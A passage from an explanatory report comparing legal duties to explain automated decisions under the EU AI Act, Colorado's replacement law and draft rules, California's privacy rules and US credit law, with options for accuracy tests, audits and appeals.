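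The exemption could last well beyond 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that if a vendor has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the date, it can go on selling identical units without the additional obligations. The Madrid employer could buy the same ranking tool in 2029 and still claim the exemption. A lender that refits its model on new data every year but keeps the same inputs and method may also argue that the design has not changed, even though the reasons for refusing the same person are now different. Public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but private deployers do not.

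People may also have trouble finding a regulator. Article 85 lets them complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Most member states were not on track to set one up by August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). A legislature that wants such a right to work from a certain date should give it its own start date and say separately whether it covers systems already in use.

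### Colorado's return to principal reasons

Colorado's governor signed the law replacing the Colorado AI Act on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a pending lawsuit by x.AI could delay it. The law covers employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits, with broad exemptions for health-care organisations and for insurers that already follow the state's insurance rules on algorithms.

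A person has rights under the law if an automated system "materially influenced" a decision against them. This means that the system's output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The organisation's duty to explain can therefore apply even when a human reviews the decision. Within 30 days, the organisation must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, tell the person how to find out which types and sources of data the system used, and explain their rights. The person can ask to correct false data and have a human reconsider the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". They cannot demand correction of a score or prediction.

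The law does not expressly require the organisation to give its reasons. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, would add that requirement. The organisation would have to state the "principal reason(s)" specifically and accurately, and it would be breaking the law if it could not explain how the system influenced the decision. The quoted phrase comes from the 1970s credit duty, where it is central, and the draft rules also adopt the position of the CFPB's withdrawn circulars.

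The draft provisions on reasons also borrow some of Regulation B's weaknesses. One of their examples of a sufficiently specific reason is the applicant's "credit score and length of employment", which doesn't tell her whether she had been in her job for too short a time. Another is "health condition information", a category as broad as the "purchasing history" that the CFPB criticised. Like Regulation B, the provisions don't specify a reference applicant, a way to divide joint effects or a test of accuracy.

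In other respects the draft improves on the credit duty. If a principal reason is an inference, the organisation must identify both the inference and the data behind it. In the draft's example, a landlord who charges a double deposit because a model predicts property damage must disclose the risk score of 82 out of 100 and the rental history and credit score used to produce it. If the system rejected someone because information was missing, the organisation must identify that information. The rules would also cover decisions that do not require a credit notice, such as a bank's decision to send an overdue card debt to collections.

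When an organisation has bought its model, the law requires the developer to give it the information reasonably necessary to make these disclosures. The draft rules add that developers should include instructions, where appropriate, for finding the main factors behind a particular output. A lender could no longer easily blame the developer for being unable to explain a decision, though the developer may withhold trade secrets if it tells the lender that it has done so.

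Colorado's law will make less difference to refused loan applicants. A federal credit notice satisfies the law if it also contains the information the state requires. Under the draft rules, the lender would add details about the system, its data and the applicant's state rights, but the reasons would still come from the federal notice.

The details may change, because the department issued a revised draft on 6 October and must adopt final rules by 1 January. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) that the revision kept the 1 January start date. The department had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber asked for at least twelve months to prepare and a narrower presumption about when a system materially influences a decision.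 Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules.

### California's narrower trigger

California's rules come from its consumer privacy law. The state's privacy agency finalised them in September 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls the two states' thresholds vastly different.

The Californian rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business is outside them if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This definition of human involvement is demanding enough to exclude a reviewer who approves refusals without analysing them. But the applicant still has to rely on the business's account of what its reviewer did, as under the GDPR.

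Where the rules apply, a business must give notice before using the technology for a significant decision. If the person affected asks, the business must explain the purpose, the logic and the outcome for that person. People can also opt out in some cases, but a business often doesn't have to offer this if it lets them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

California's rules will do little for people refused loans, because the state's privacy law exempts personal data covered by federal financial privacy law. This exemption takes most consumer loan applications out of scope. Colorado's law reaches data sets that California exempts, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026). California's law also applies to businesses, not public agencies, so it would not cover a state welfare system.

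| Law | What triggers the duty to explain | Does real human involvement end the duty? | What the person can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Any refusal of credit | No | The principal reasons |
| GDPR | A significant decision that is solely automated | Yes | The procedure and principles applied to their data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a listed high-risk system | No | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
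| Colorado | An adverse decision that a system materially influenced | No, if the output still affected the outcome | The system's role and data, plus the principal reasons under the draft rules |
| California | A significant decision in which technology replaces human judgement | Yes | The purpose, logic and outcome |

The laws written for automated systems extend the duty to explain to decisions about jobs, housing and other matters that US credit law does not cover. None defines an accurate explanation more precisely than the older duties do.

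### Enforcing the general duty

The CFPB argued in its withdrawn circulars that the existing duty to explain was enough if lenders obeyed it. Some EU governments argued similarly for technology-neutral rules when they opposed a special GDPR rule for AI.

This approach needs no new definition of AI and can begin at once. It works well against obvious failures, such as a letter that lists credit history when the application contained none. It works less well when several answers are defensible, because an enforcer who thinks a letter is wrong must show what the right reasons were. More enforcement would slowly produce more court rulings on reference applicants and joint effects, but the CFPB is cutting back.

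### Specifying the comparison and the test

A legislature could keep the general duty and have a regulator fill these gaps. Shanklin and colleagues come closest to this position, although they do not propose a complete rule.

The regulator could require lenders to compare each refused applicant with a random sample of people who only just passed. A fixed rule would remove the disagreement that Sudjianto and Burakov found between random and similar references. Lenders could still add a comparison with similar people, labelled as advice.

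An accuracy test is harder to choose, because the drafter must first decide what the law is for. One test would require that repairing the listed factors lower the applicant's risk score at least as much as repairing any other list of the same length. The letter in Shanklin and colleagues' example, which names delinquency and inquiries, would fail this test. The same letter would pass a test that required the listed factors to account for as much of the score as possible by themselves. The first test suits a law meant to help people improve or correct their files, and the second suits a law meant to reveal what was enough to cause the denial.

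Either test would be technology-neutral, since an examiner could run it on a scorecard or a neural network. A rule about results should also last longer than comment 5, which describes a calculation, particularly if the statute sets out only the general duty and the regulator can update the test.

If a rule specifies a test, lenders can tune their letters to pass it, and every test leaves something out. Small lenders may have to buy the tools. A precise rule could also keep lenders using a method that researchers later find to be poor, so the regulator should review it regularly. A more modest rule would only require lenders to record their references, groupings and method before refusing anyone.

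### Relying more on audits and appeals

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to explanation could create a "transparency fallacy". Most people lack the time and expertise to use an explanation, so offering one may look like accountability without providing it. Edwards and Veale put more hope in other parts of the GDPR, including impact assessments, certification and building safeguards into systems from the start. Selbst and Barocas see value in explaining models, but argue that explanations often cannot show whether a model's rules are justified. They want institutions to document the choices they made while building a system, such as what to predict and which data to use, so that others can judge those choices.

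The welfare cases support this position, since outcome checks exposed both the bias in Amsterdam's readable model and the errors in Australia's averaging. An agency can check 400 randomly chosen debts and estimate the share that are wrong to within about 5 percentage points. Comparing error rates between two groups takes more cases. If the true rates were 20 and 25 percent, the agency would need roughly 1,100 cases from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A small lender may not have that many, so a regulator would have to pool data from several lenders.

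Audits don't replace giving individuals reasons for decisions about them. A model that is right 95 percent of the time can pass an audit and still refuse someone because her file contains another person's debt. She needs to know which entry counted against her and to have someone correct it. An appeal can help if the reviewer looks beyond the score. Colorado's definition of meaningful human review is a good standard for such appeals. It requires the reviewer to be trained, have the power to change the decision, consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output.

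An audit also needs a legal standard to enforce. In the US, an auditor's finding that a lender's model refuses one group far more often carries less legal weight now that Regulation B no longer includes the effects test. Colorado has moved in the same direction. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the replacement for the state's 2024 law drops both the impact assessments that law would have required and the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Colorado's ordinary anti-discrimination laws still apply, but the new law mostly provides notices and individual rights, the kind of remedy that Edwards and Veale trusted least.

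Article 77 of the AI Act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems. If the documentation doesn't show whether someone broke the law, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. These powers could expose patterns that no individual letter reveals. But the duty to produce most of that documentation has been postponed to December 2027, so these bodies may have little to request until then.

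All of these approaches depend on someone being able to enforce them. People refused credit can sue under US credit law, but only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties in Colorado's new law. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before taking action. The legislature provided $46,190 for the work in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming it would need less than half of one full-time post.
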